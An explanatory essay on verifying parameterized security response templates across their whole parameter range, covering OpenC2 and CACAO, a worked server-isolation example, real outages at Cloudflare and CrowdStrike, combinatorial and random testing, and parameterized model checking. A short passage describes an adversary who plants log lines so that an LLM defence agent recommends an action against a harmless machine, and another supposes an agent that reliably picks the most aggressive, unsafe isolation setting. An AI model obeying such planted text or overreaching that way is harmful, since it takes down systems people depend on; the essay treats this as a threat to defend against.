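# Verifying parameterized response templates across their whole parameter range

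## What is a response template, and what does it mean to verify all of it?

A response template is a predefined defensive action with blanks in it, such as blocking an address, disabling an account, or cutting a group of servers off from the network. Security teams write templates before an incident so that nobody has to design a response during an attack. The blanks, or parameters, stand for details that nobody can know beforehand, such as which machines are affected, from when, and for how long. A person or a program, increasingly a language model, fills them in when the template is used. A template with a value in every blank is called an instance, or setting.

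Defensive actions can do damage because most of them disable or restrict part of a system. Quarantining a server, for example, stops it from serving customers. A careful team tests a template before relying on it, but tests cover only the settings somebody thought to try. Verifying the whole template means showing that no setting the interface accepts can put the system in a bad state. The methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of programs and machines, and many of them are decades older than AI-run defence.

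### Commands and playbooks

Perhaps the simplest standard form of such a template is the command in OpenC2 (Open Command and Control), a language for sending defensive orders from one machine to another. OASIS, the standards consortium behind it, issued a draft of version 2.0 in May 2024. Every command has an action and a target. The action comes from a closed list of twenty verbs, among them deny, contain, stop and restore. The target is whatever the action applies to, such as a device, a file or a range of network addresses. Optional arguments settle the timing through a start time, a stop time and a duration. The sender may give at most two of these, and the third follows from

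stop time = start time + duration.

If the sender gives no timing, the action starts now, the duration is infinite and the stop time is never. The draft's example of a quarantine consists of the verb "contain" and a device identifier, with no timing arguments, so a receiver that follows the rules will isolate that device immediately and indefinitely. If the sender does give a duration, any whole number from zero upwards is valid. The designers could have capped durations, as they did port numbers, which must lie between 0 and 65,535, but they chose not to. That is reasonable in a general-purpose language, since a hospital and a web shop need different limits, but it leaves the limit to whoever builds the template. OASIS also places the decision to act outside the language's scope, assuming that somebody has already made it and that the action is warranted.

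In OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (November 2023), a playbook is a workflow of actions whose steps can run in sequence or in parallel, branch on a condition, loop, or wait for a set delay. CACAO playbooks can also contain commands written in OpenC2, another standard (Mavroeidis, Eis and colleagues, 2021, *On the Integration of Course of Action Playbooks*). The blanks in a playbook are its variables. An author can declare a variable constant, so its value can't change, or external, so the caller supplies its initial value. Each variable has a type, a description and a value, but no field for the smallest or largest value allowed.

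The metadata are just as coarse. Mavroeidis and colleagues propose giving each playbook a single impact score from 0 to 100, whatever values a caller passes in, so taking four servers offline for an hour gets the same score as taking one offline for a minute. The range can also change after the playbook is written. *CCR* (2026), a proposal for a shared registry of CACAO connectors, points out that engineers have to keep adapting the bindings between playbooks and security products as the products' interfaces change.

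### How an AI fills in the blanks

Researchers are now letting language models choose the response. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites seventeen works on automating incident response, including one that describes a system that interprets playbooks written in ordinary prose and branches on intermediate results.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, show how such a choice can work. Their system takes an alert, adds facts about the user and the machines, and has a language model propose explanations. A separate component compares each explanation with a graph of the network and its access rights, and discards the ones that the network makes impossible. A formula then ranks the available responses:

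score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact.

In the worked example, a finance employee's account on the workstation ws-fin-27 requests access to a database server it has never used. The model assigned a confidence of 0.74 to stolen credentials, 0.52 to abuse of login tickets, and 0.21 to an innocent misconfiguration, which the graph check then ruled out. Isolating the workstation scored 0.599 (containment 0.92, business impact 0.15), disabling the account 0.498, and monitoring alone 0.105. The cycle took about half a second. This was a proof of concept on a synthetic 50-node network, with actions performed only as dry runs, so it shows how such a system chooses a response but provides little evidence of how well it chooses.

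The formula weighs harm against containment, so isolation would still have ranked above disabling the account with a business impact of 0.48, more than three times the estimate. Roy and Singh add a separate check that sends plans with a high projected impact to a human analyst. A safety property is stricter than the formula because it rules out a bad state no matter how much containment the action provides. The winning recommendation also specifies an action and a target but no start time or duration. Translated literally into an OpenC2 command, it would take effect immediately and never expire.

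Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built something closer to a template in the strict sense. Their language model picks one of six intents, such as "block IP" or "kill process", and supplies the argument. A management server checks the form of the argument and inserts it into a ready-made command, so the model never writes commands. In a live exercise with 54 simulated alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six would have blocked the right address. One was a "kill process" action with the wrong type of identifier, which the form check would have rejected. The other four were well formed but would have blocked an address in a scenario that called for disabling a user account. All 41 needed human approval, and the system dispatched none of them.

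In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), the actions take effect, but in an emulated network. Thirteen of the 18 trials ended in a validated network block, between 26 and 76 seconds after the first prompt. The software checks that a report has the required fields with the right types, and that the requested action is on the allowed list. Checks on the range of a value are planned but not yet implemented, and the system does not yet support blocks with a time limit.

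A check on form establishes that the template accepts an instance, but not that the instance is safe. Determining safety for all instances at once requires a few definitions.

### The running example

The template isolate(k, s, d) cuts k servers out of a group of 10, starting at minute s, for d minutes. Its interface accepts only whole numbers, with k from 1 to 4, s from 0 to 239, and d from 1 to 60. At least 6 servers must keep serving. From minute 120 to minute 150, planned maintenance takes out one more server that the template has not already isolated.

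- The parameter range P is the set of all settings the interface accepts. A single setting is p = (k, s, d), and there are 4 × 240 × 60 = 57,600 of them.
- The system model M(p) is a mathematical description of how the system behaves under setting p: its possible states, the states it can start in, and which state can follow which. Here a state consists of the current minute and the number of servers that are serving.
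- The safety property, written φ, is a statement that the system never reaches some bad state. Here the bad state is one with fewer than 6 servers serving.

The notation M(p) ⊨ φ means that φ holds in every behaviour of M(p). If a team tests n settings, and tests each of them thoroughly, it learns that

M(p₁) ⊨ φ, M(p₂) ⊨ φ, …, M(pₙ) ⊨ φ.

To verify the template is to establish that

M(p) ⊨ φ for every p in P.

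Testing n settings establishes nothing about the others unless a further argument connects them, for instance that a shorter isolation is always at least as safe as a longer one with the same start. The settings at which φ holds make up the safe region, and the template passes if the safe region is all of P.

For isolate, the safe region falls short of that. Outside the maintenance period 10 − k servers are serving, which is never below 6. During maintenance the number is 9 − k, which is 6 for k = 3 and 5 for k = 4. So the template fails exactly when it isolates four servers and the isolation overlaps the maintenance. The isolation runs from minute s up to minute s + d, the maintenance from 120 up to 150, and two periods overlap when each begins before the other ends. The unsafe set is therefore

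k = 4, s < 150 and s + d > 120.

Counting it takes one pass over the start minutes, with k = 4 throughout:

| Start minute s | Unsafe durations | Unsafe settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | none | 0 |
| 61 to 119 | longer than 120 − s minutes | 1 + 2 + … + 59 = 1,770 |
| 120 to 149 | all 60 | 30 × 60 = 1,800 |
| 150 to 239 | none | 0 |

That makes 3,570 unsafe settings out of 57,600, or 6.2%. No single parameter accounts for them. Four servers can safely go offline in 10,830 of the settings, and every duration from 1 to 60 minutes is safe at some start times and unsafe at others. One extra minute can make a safe setting unsafe. For example, isolate(4, 90, 30) returns its servers at minute 120 and is safe, while isolate(4, 90, 31) leaves the group with five servers for one minute. A tester who tried the eight extreme settings, with each parameter at its minimum or maximum, would find all eight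 safe.

### Model checking and proof

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a system model for a violation of a stated property. The program begins with every permitted starting state, computes the states that can follow, and repeats this for each new state, keeping a record so that it never explores the same one twice. If it reaches a bad state, it returns the path that led there as a counterexample, such as choosing isolate(4, 90, 31), running to minute 120 and counting five servers. If it runs out of new states without reaching a bad one, the property holds in the model. To cover a whole parameter range, an engineer leaves k, s and d open in the starting state, and the search tries every combination. With 57,600 settings and 300 minutes to follow in each, the example has about 17 million states, which an ordinary computer can search easily. But if the template measures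 s and d in milliseconds instead of minutes, the number of settings rises to about 207 trillion, even before the model includes any detail of the servers. If a parameter has no upper limit, like the duration in OpenC2, a search that tries every value will never finish.

A proof treats the parameters as symbols and so covers many settings at once. If k is at most 3, isolation and maintenance together remove at most four servers, so at least six remain. This argument covers 43,200 settings, and because it does not involve s or d, it would still hold for isolations lasting a year. For k = 4, a proof needs the assumption that the isolation ends by minute 120 or starts at minute 150 or later. Software can check steps like these. A solver for arithmetic formulas searches for numbers that satisfy the assumptions but break the conclusion, and either finds some or establishes that there are none.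 Finding a proof usually takes more human thought than setting up a search, and a failed attempt may mean only that the argument was too weak.

The full claim is false for the current isolate template, so it can't be proved, and the designer has to change the template. Lowering the limit on k to 3 would make every allowed setting safe, but it would also exclude 10,830 harmless ones. Rejecting exactly the settings that overlap the maintenance would keep those, but the template would then depend on an accurate maintenance calendar.

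### The range is whatever the interface accepts

So far we have taken P as given. In a real system, the interface may accept a wider range than the designer has in mind, and a proof about the designer's range doesn't cover the other values the interface accepts.

In March 2013 Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, went offline for about an hour because of one of its own defensive filters. Prince gave the company's account in *Today's Outage Post Mortem*. During an attack on a customer's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, an internal profiling tool reported that the attack packets were between 99,971 and 99,985 bytes long. The largest packets sent across the internet are typically around 1,500 bytes, and Cloudflare's own network allowed at most 4,470. A member of the operations team nevertheless wrote a rule to drop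 packets of the reported length. Flowspec, a protocol for distributing filter rules to many routers, accepted the rule and relayed it to the company's edge network, which spanned 23 data centres. The rule should have matched no packets, but the routers used up their memory and crashed, and many stayed down until someone at the data centre reset them by hand.

The filter was a template in this sense: drop packets to this address, on this port, with a length between x and y. Presumably nobody designed it with x = 99,971 in mind, but that value was in its range because no stage rejected it. *Cloudflare is down*, by the network operator danny (2013), lists the stages: the profiler produced the figure, Cloudflare's operator did not spot it, the router software compiled the configuration without reporting an error, and the receiving routers crashed. Under the current Flowspec standard, the IETF's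 *RFC 8955*, routers should encode a packet length in one or two bytes, which caps it at 65,535. The 2013 values are well above that limit.

Ben Dale, a network engineer whose messages appear in the same thread as Wallace's *Cloudflare offline* (2013), reproduced the crash in a lab and saw memory use rise from 37% to 99% within moments. He also tried lengths of 65,537 and 65,555 bytes, which are equally impossible, and nothing happened. Someone who tested only those values could have wrongly concluded that the router handled oversized lengths. Juniper, which made the routers, said in CRN's *Juniper Router Failure Blamed In CloudFlare Outage* (2013) that it believed the trigger was a fault it had identified the previous October, when it also released a patch. Dale confirmed that a newer software release stopped the crash, but the router still accepted abnormally high lengths.

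Whoever verifies a template therefore has to read P off the interface, and then either narrow the interface or verify everything it lets in. The model needs the same care. If M(p) had described the filter purely as a rule for matching packets, verification would have passed it, since a rule that matches nothing drops nothing. The failure was in the router's memory. (The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world, also began with input that one component accepted and another could not handle.)

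### Who or what chooses the value

How much an unsafe region matters depends on how the parameter values are chosen. Sometimes the author fixes them in advance. If a playbook contains isolate(3, 60, 30) with all three values declared constant, only that setting will ever run, so it is the only one of the 57,600 that needs checking.

Values can also come from a random draw, or from something that behaves like one, such as incidents that arrive at unrelated times. If every setting is equally likely, the unsafe region's share of the parameter range is the fraction of uses in which isolate breaks the safety property, which is 6.2%. A different distribution changes the figure, but anyone who knows the distribution can calculate it, and random tests drawn from the same distribution will estimate it.

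An agent with a goal breaks this link between the size of the region and the risk, even if it is neither malicious nor malfunctioning. Suppose an agent scores settings of isolate the way AgentSOC scores actions, and estimates that cutting off more servers for longer improves containment. Unless the penalty for business impact outweighs that benefit, the agent will choose k = 4 and d = 60 every time. Only the start will vary, depending on when the alarm comes. With those two values, 89 of the 240 possible start minutes are unsafe, or 37%, although neither the template nor the unsafe set has changed.

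An attacker can make failures more frequent. Koutidis and colleagues assume an adversary who controls some of the log lines that the language model reads and wants the model to recommend an action against a harmless machine. Against isolate, this adversary would only need to set off the alarm during the maintenance period, and the setting the agent usually chooses would then fail every time. A different agent that checks the maintenance calendar might never choose an unsafe setting. The 6.2% is the same in each of these cases, so it cannot estimate the risk once an agent is choosing. A proof that covers every value the AI could output avoids this problem because it does not depend on predicting which values the AI will choose.

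## Where does unsafe behaviour hide, and how much of it can testing find?

Most teams test their templates rather than prove properties of them, and testing does find faults. But a team's tests tend to resemble one another, and so do the ways people use a template in its first months. Two outages at security companies, both with detailed public accounts, came from settings nobody had tried.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

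CrowdStrike sells a program called a sensor, which runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a memory error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends out many of its detection rules in separate data files, so that it can react to new attacks without changing the sensor. An engineer writes a rule, which CrowdStrike calls a "template instance", by filling in the fields of a "template type". These templates detect attacks rather than respond to them, but they are built like response templates.

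CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template type for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The template type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code passed only 20 values to the interpreter, the component that compares rules with what is happening on the computer. Any rule that used the 21st value would make the interpreter read past the end of its list.

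For five months, no rule made the interpreter try to read the missing value for field 21. A field can contain a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything, and the interpreter never tried to read the value when field 21 contained a wildcard. The developers had automated 12 test cases to represent normal use, selecting the test data by hand and putting a wildcard in field 21 every time. The template type also passed a stress test, and the first several instances sent to customers had the wildcard too.

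On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more instances, and one of them had a specific pattern in field 21. A checking program compared the new instances with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved them. When the sensors on customers' machines tried to read the 21st value, the machines crashed.

Even a thousand tests with a wildcard in field 21 would have passed, just as the 12 did. If the developers had chosen between a wildcard and a pattern at random for each test, with equal probability, the chance of getting 12 wildcards would have been 1 in 4,096. CrowdStrike has since added automated tests that put something other than a wildcard in each field of every template type. It also corrected the number of inputs and made the interpreter check the length of the list before reading from it.

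### Cloudflare, December 2025

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when engineers tried to protect customers from a serious, newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers enlarged the memory buffer in which the company's firewall inspects incoming requests, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned it off, since nobody needed it at the time.

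To do so they used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. Staff had used it in several earlier incidents, and they followed the standard procedure this time. Every firewall rule has a filter, which selects traffic, and an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The testing tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules, and nobody had applied the killswitch to a rule of that type before.

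The killswitch made the firewall skip the rule, as intended. The software then collected the results, and for each rule with the action "execute", it looked up a record of what the further set of rules had found. The skipped rule had no such record, so the lookup failed, and visitors to the affected websites got an error page. The change had reached the whole network within about a minute, and the affected customers accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Engineers reversed the change after 25 minutes.

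The faulty line had been in the code for years. The killswitch worked on rules with other actions, and "execute" rules worked as long as nobody disabled them, so testing either feature on its own would not have found the error. The failure affected only customers who were on the older of two versions of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles requests, and who used a set of ready-made rules that Cloudflare maintains. The newer version, written in Rust, did not have the error.

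Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that reliability features like killswitches are worth having, but that each one adds complexity that can cause new failures. Response templates have the same problem, and they rarely run, so a template with a clean record over five years may have run with only a few different settings.

### Interaction faults and covering arrays

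The CrowdStrike crash depended on the value in a single field. Cloudflare's outage came from an interaction fault, which appears only when two or more parameters have particular values together. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its delivery rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Neither condition caused the failure alone. A fault that requires particular values of t parameters is called a t-way fault, so the medical device had a two-way fault and CrowdStrike's template type had a one-way fault.

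Combinatorial testing targets faults triggered by particular combinations of parameter values. A test suite has t-way coverage if, for any t of the parameters, every combination of their listed values occurs in at least one test. Such a suite is called a covering array of strength t, and testing at strength 2 is usually called pairwise testing. A covering array of strength t triggers every fault that needs t or fewer of the listed values, but finding the fault also requires recognizing that the test failed.

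The method saves work because each test covers many combinations at once. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give the example of three on-off switches, which have eight possible settings. The four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 achieve pairwise coverage because they include all of 00, 01, 10 and 11 for any two switches. The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 34 switches there are 17 billion possible settings, but 33 tests can cover every combination of any three switches.

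For n parameters with v values each, the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to

vᵗ × log n.

Adding parameters therefore requires few extra tests, but adding values to each parameter requires many. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this research took place, advises testers to keep each parameter to fewer than about ten values.

Combinatorial testing suits the template isolate(k, s, d) poorly because two of its three parameters have many values, one 240 and the other 60. Those two form 14,400 pairs, and each test covers one pair, so pairwise coverage takes at least 14,400 tests. Three-way coverage means testing all 57,600 settings. In practice, a tester would pick a few values of each parameter and cover the combinations of those.

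### A suite that covers every pair and misses the failure

Suppose a tester keeps all four values of k but picks only 0 and 90 for the start minute s, and only 20 and 60 for the duration d. That leaves 16 settings. Just one of them is unsafe, isolate(4, 90, 60), which keeps four servers offline from minute 90 to minute 150 and so overlaps the whole maintenance period. Pairwise coverage needs at least eight tests, because there are eight combinations of k and s. This suite manages it with exactly eight:

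| Test | k | s | d | Isolation ends at minute | Fewest servers serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 90 | 60 | 150 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 90 | 60 | 150 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 6 |

All eight tests pass. Test 8 combines four servers with a start at minute 90, test 7 combines four servers with a duration of 60 minutes, and tests 2 and 6 combine a start at minute 90 with a duration of 60 minutes. No test combines all three values.

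The tester's suite missed the unsafe setting, but seven of the 14 eight-test suites that cover every pair include it. Picking eight of the 16 settings at random also gives a 50% chance of including it, so pairwise coverage is no better than random selection at finding this fault.

The choice of values matters as much as the choice of combinations. If the tester had picked minute 130 instead of minute 90, every pairwise suite would have exposed the problem, because a four-server isolation that begins during maintenance fails whatever its duration. So the same flaw is a two-way fault at some start times and a three-way fault at others. Picking 130 takes either luck or a suspicion that something happens around then, and forming that suspicion is most of the work of finding the flaw.

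*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of untested combinations as a guide to the remaining risk, since nobody has shown that the software behaves correctly on them. The suite above covers every pair on the tester's grid but only half of the three-way combinations there. It tries 8 of the 57,600 settings in the full parameter range.

### How many parameters do real failures involve?

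The example above would matter little in practice if nearly all real faults involved only one or two parameters. In 1999 NIST began collecting data on how many parameters real faults involve. The table, from Kuhn and colleagues, gives the cumulative percentage of failures that testers could trigger by setting at most the stated number of parameters. A dash means the figure had already reached 100% or the study did not report it.

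| Software | One parameter | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to five | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | – | – |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | – | – |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | – |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | – | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | – |

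The samples vary a good deal. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large scientific data system at NASA. The medical figures come from 15 years of US product recalls, but only 109 of the 342 software-related recalls had enough detail to use. The browser and server were early releases of Mozilla and Apache. The collision-avoidance row differs from the others because researchers planted those errors, as Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

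No failure in the table needed more than six parameters to trigger it, but pairwise testing would have missed from 3% of the failures (medical devices) to 47% (collision avoidance). In a separate data set of 3,045 publicly reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities, a single parameter was enough to trigger 93%, and three were enough for all of them.

Based on these numbers, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing at strengths of four to six as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that such testing is not guaranteed to find every defect.

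Later work mostly fits the pattern. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) collected 135 known faults from 24 open-source programs, all of which appear only when certain options are on or off. One or two options were enough to trigger 83% of the faults. One fault needed seven options to be off together, one more than the maximum in NIST's data. Pairwise and stronger suites each caught more than 92% of the faults, and those of strength five and six caught all of them. Those results came from treating each source file separately and ignoring rules about which options can go together. When the researchers added the real rules for Linux, they could not build a three-way suite because the computation ran out of memory on a machine with 120 gigabytes.

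Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) concluded in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that the share of value combinations a test suite covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it finds. They generated 295,624 test suites for eight programs, including the Linux kernel, and ran them against real and artificial faults.

The clearest counterexample comes from software that depends on time. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports tests on 37 programs from a train control system. The researchers made 1,368 faulty versions, each with one small change, such as replacing an on-delay timer with an off-delay timer. They expected combinatorial tests to catch over 90% of these. On average, pairwise suites caught 52%, three-way suites 57% and four-way suites 61%, with no statistically significant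 differences between them. The researchers suggested trying combinations of more parameters and other ways of designing tests. They also noted that a train controller's behaviour depends on receiving the right values at the right moments, and that tests which took this into account might cover more of the code. Planted faults may differ from natural ones, so the result does not refute the NIST data. But Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and two of the three parameters of isolate are times.

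The limit of six is uncertain because the data contain only failures that somebody encountered and managed to explain. A fault that needs eight unusual values at once would rarely cause a failure, and whoever encountered it might never work out the cause. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that as testing removes the easier faults, the ones that remain may involve more parameters. More importantly for templates, the limit concerns only how many parameters matter, not which of their values to try. The fault in isolate involves at most three parameters, and the suite above still misses it.

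Some of the relevant conditions may not be parameters. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors, at least one of them indirect. They expect combinatorial testing to find such bugs if the indirect factors are present during the test. In the isolate template, the maintenance period is an indirect factor. A team that tries the template on a test network with no maintenance scheduled could run all 57,600 settings and see every one pass.

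### What random tests can establish

Drawing settings at random requires no theory about where the faults are. Call the unsafe share of the parameter range p. A single random test misses the unsafe region with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For isolate, p is 3,570/57,600, or about 0.062, so sixteen random tests miss every unsafe setting with probability 0.938¹⁶ ≈ 0.36. A 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe setting requires 0.938ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 47 tests. A 99% chance takes at least 72.

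These numbers barely depend on how many settings there are. If the template measured s and d in milliseconds, the range would hold trillions of settings, but the unsafe share would only rise from 6.2% to 6.25%, and 47 tests would still be enough. Pairwise coverage of that range would be infeasible. Random sampling also did well in the study by Medeiros and colleagues, finding 92% of the faults on average.

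Testing a sample of settings can miss small unsafe regions. If only one of the 57,600 settings were unsafe, a tester would have to try 54,720 different settings for a 95% chance of finding it.

Widespread faults can also obscure rare ones. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) describes an experiment that built and tested all 26,256 configurations of a version of JHipster, a tool that generates web applications. Two people spent four months building the test system, and the run then took 4,376 hours of computing time, spread over 80 machines and four nights. The failure rate was 35.7%. At that rate, seven random tests give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But a single fault can make thousands of configurations fail, so those seven tests would probably reveal the most widespread faults and give little evidence about rare ones.

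Now suppose that n random tests have all passed. The unsafe share might be zero, or it might be small enough that the tests missed it. A statistician would ask how large p could be before a clean run became implausible. Taking 5% as the threshold, the largest such p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table applies both formulas.

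| Random tests | Chance of missing every unsafe setting of isolate | Upper bound on the unsafe share if all tests pass (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 36% | 17% |
| 47 | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.17% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5 in a billion | 1.0% |

A team that runs 300 random tests without a failure can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the settings are unsafe. The 95% means that if more than 1% were unsafe, 300 random tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the unsafe share is below 1%. To get that probability, the team would need to say how likely it considered each possible share before testing. If it considered all shares equally likely, the chance that the next random setting fails would be 1/(n + 2) after n clean tests, or about 0.3% after 300.

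The bound shrinks as testing continues but never reaches zero. Getting it below one setting in 57,600 would take about 173,000 random tests, three times as many as testing every setting once.

The bound also requires that the draws are independent, the test environment behaves like the real one, and somebody recognises a failure when it happens. The result is a share of settings drawn in a particular way, so it no longer measures risk once an AI selects the settings by some other rule. The 12 tests at CrowdStrike did not meet the first condition. The developers chose those cases by hand, with the same value in field 21 each time, so the upper bound of 22% that the formula gives for n = 12 did not apply to them.

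### Searching for failures on purpose

Random tests ignore what earlier tests found. A directed search uses each result to decide what to try next. When the aim is to find a violation of a stated safety property, engineers call this falsification. It needs a score that measures how close a run came to a violation. For isolate, an obvious choice is the number of servers to spare at the worst moment:

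ρ(p) = (fewest servers serving at any minute under setting p) − 6.

The score is negative exactly when the setting is unsafe, so the search minimizes it. A simple version changes one parameter at a time and keeps any change that lowers the score. Suppose it starts with isolate(2, 130, 20), which falls within the maintenance period and scores 1. Raising k to 3 lowers the score to 0, and raising it to 4 lowers it to −1, so the search finds a violation on its third run.

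The same search gets stuck from a different starting point. The setting isolate(2, 30, 20) ends long before maintenance and scores 2. Raising k to 4 lowers the score to 0, but small changes to the start or duration then have no effect until the isolation touches the maintenance period, so the score doesn't show which way to go. Finding k = 4 still helps, because 24.8% of the settings with k = 4 are unsafe, compared with 6.2% of all settings. If the tester fixes k at 4 and picks start times and durations at random, 11 tests give a 95% chance of finding an unsafe setting, compared with 47 tests if k is also picked at random.

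A more detailed score would let the search progress again. For example, the tester could add the number of minutes between the isolation and the maintenance. The setting isolate(4, 30, 20) ends at minute 50, 70 minutes before the maintenance. Extending the isolation to 60 minutes cuts the gap to 30, moving the start to minute 60 closes it, and starting one minute later produces a violation. But to write that score, the tester has to know that maintenance matters. Often nobody knows this, and the tester can't learn it from the measurements either. In the lab tests of Cloudflare's 2013 router crash, a search that started from either of the two harmless packet lengths would have had nothing to guide it.

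Adaptive stress testing extends the idea to systems that face chance events. Engineers developed it for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the dangerous cases arise from an unlucky series of pilot actions and sensor errors. A search program picks these events step by step in a simulation. It receives a reward if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. Each step also adds the logarithm of the chosen event's probability to the total reward. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the series with the highest total among those that end in failure is the most likely one.

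Suppose that servers in the running example can also crash by themselves, and that the chance of losing a serving machine in any minute is 1 in 10,000. isolate(4, 0, 60) leaves six servers, so one crash causes a violation, while isolate(3, 0, 60) leaves seven, so it takes two. A series with one crash has a probability of about 10⁻⁴ and one with two crashes about 10⁻⁸, so the search would report the four-server case first. Over the full hour, the chance of at least one crash is about 0.6%, and of at least two about 0.002%. Random simulation would need tens of thousands of runs to produce the rarer failure once, which is the main reason for steering the search.

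If such a search finds a failure, the result is conclusive, at least for the system or simulation under test, because anyone can rerun the setting and watch it fail. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. It may have stalled on a flat part of the score, as above, or followed a slope that led away from a small unsafe region. Some search methods are mathematically guaranteed to find the lowest score eventually, but the guarantee sets no time limit. The rule of three does not help either, because runs from a directed search are not a random sample. A thousand clean runs therefore do not show that the unsafe share is below 0.3%.

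To use test results to draw conclusions about untested settings, a team needs to know how much the score can change between settings. In isolate, each additional server lowers the score by at most 1, and so does an overlap with maintenance. If a test shows that isolate(1, 0, 20) scores 3, then no setting with k up to 3 can score below 0. But the earlier proof for those settings reached the same conclusion without a test, so the test adds little to the reasoning here.

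## Can a template be proved safe for every number of targets?

The template isolate(k, s, d) runs on a group of 10 servers and cuts off at most four of them. Many real templates have no such limits. An AI may pass a containment template a list of any number of machines, and one company may use the template on 8 machines while another uses it on 8,000. Testing every group size is impossible because there is no largest size.

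A template can fail at an untested group size, just as it can at an untested start time. Suppose at least 60% of the hosts (machines) in a group must keep serving, which means at least 6 in a group of 10. When a host raises an alarm, it isolates itself if fewer than 40% of the group are already isolated. In a group of 10, four hosts can isolate themselves, and a fifth host stays online because 40% are already isolated. In a group of 12, four isolated hosts are only 33%, so a fifth host can isolate itself too, leaving 7 of 12 serving, or 58%. The rule is safe only when the group size is a multiple of five, so tests on groups of 5, 10, 20 and 100 would all pass.

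### The parameterized model checking problem

To state the question precisely, engineers describe a single host by a protocol, which consists of a finite set of local states, such as serving or isolated, and the steps between them. Every host follows the same protocol P, and Pⁿ stands for n hosts running it side by side. The parameterized model checking problem is to decide whether

Pⁿ ⊨ φ for every n ≥ 1.

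Ordinary model checking can determine whether a template is safe for any single n, but the work grows quickly as n increases. If each host has four local states, 10 hosts have about a million combined states and 20 hosts have about a trillion.

Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every protocol and every property. In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues outline the usual kind of proof, which uses the hosts as the memory of a two-counter machine. This is a very simple computer with a short program and two counters that hold whole numbers. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to a different line depending on whether a counter is zero. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine will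 ever halt.

A group of n + 1 hosts can imitate the machine's first n steps. One host is the controller, whose local state records the current line of the program. Each of the others is idle, in state A, or in state B, and the numbers of hosts in A and B are the values of the two counters. To add one to the A counter, the controller moves an idle host to A, and to subtract one it makes a host in A idle again. To test for zero, it checks whether any host is in A. Each step adds at most one to a counter, so n hosts besides the controller are enough for n steps.

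The bad state is now the one in which the controller reaches the end of the program. If the machine halts after five million steps, a large enough group reaches the bad state, but a smaller one may run out of idle hosts first. If the machine never halts, no group reaches it. An algorithm for the parameterized problem could therefore decide whether any given two-counter machine halts, which is impossible. For the same reason, no general method can calculate a group size at which a tester can safely stop, and the smallest group that fails can be enormous.

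The proof works only if the hosts can get enough information about one another, and the test for zero is the hard part. Suzuki showed in 1988 that the problem is undecidable even for identical hosts in a ring that pass around a single token carrying a message, and Emerson and Namjoshi later strengthened the result. In such a ring, the controller can test for zero by sending the token around and having any host in A mark it.

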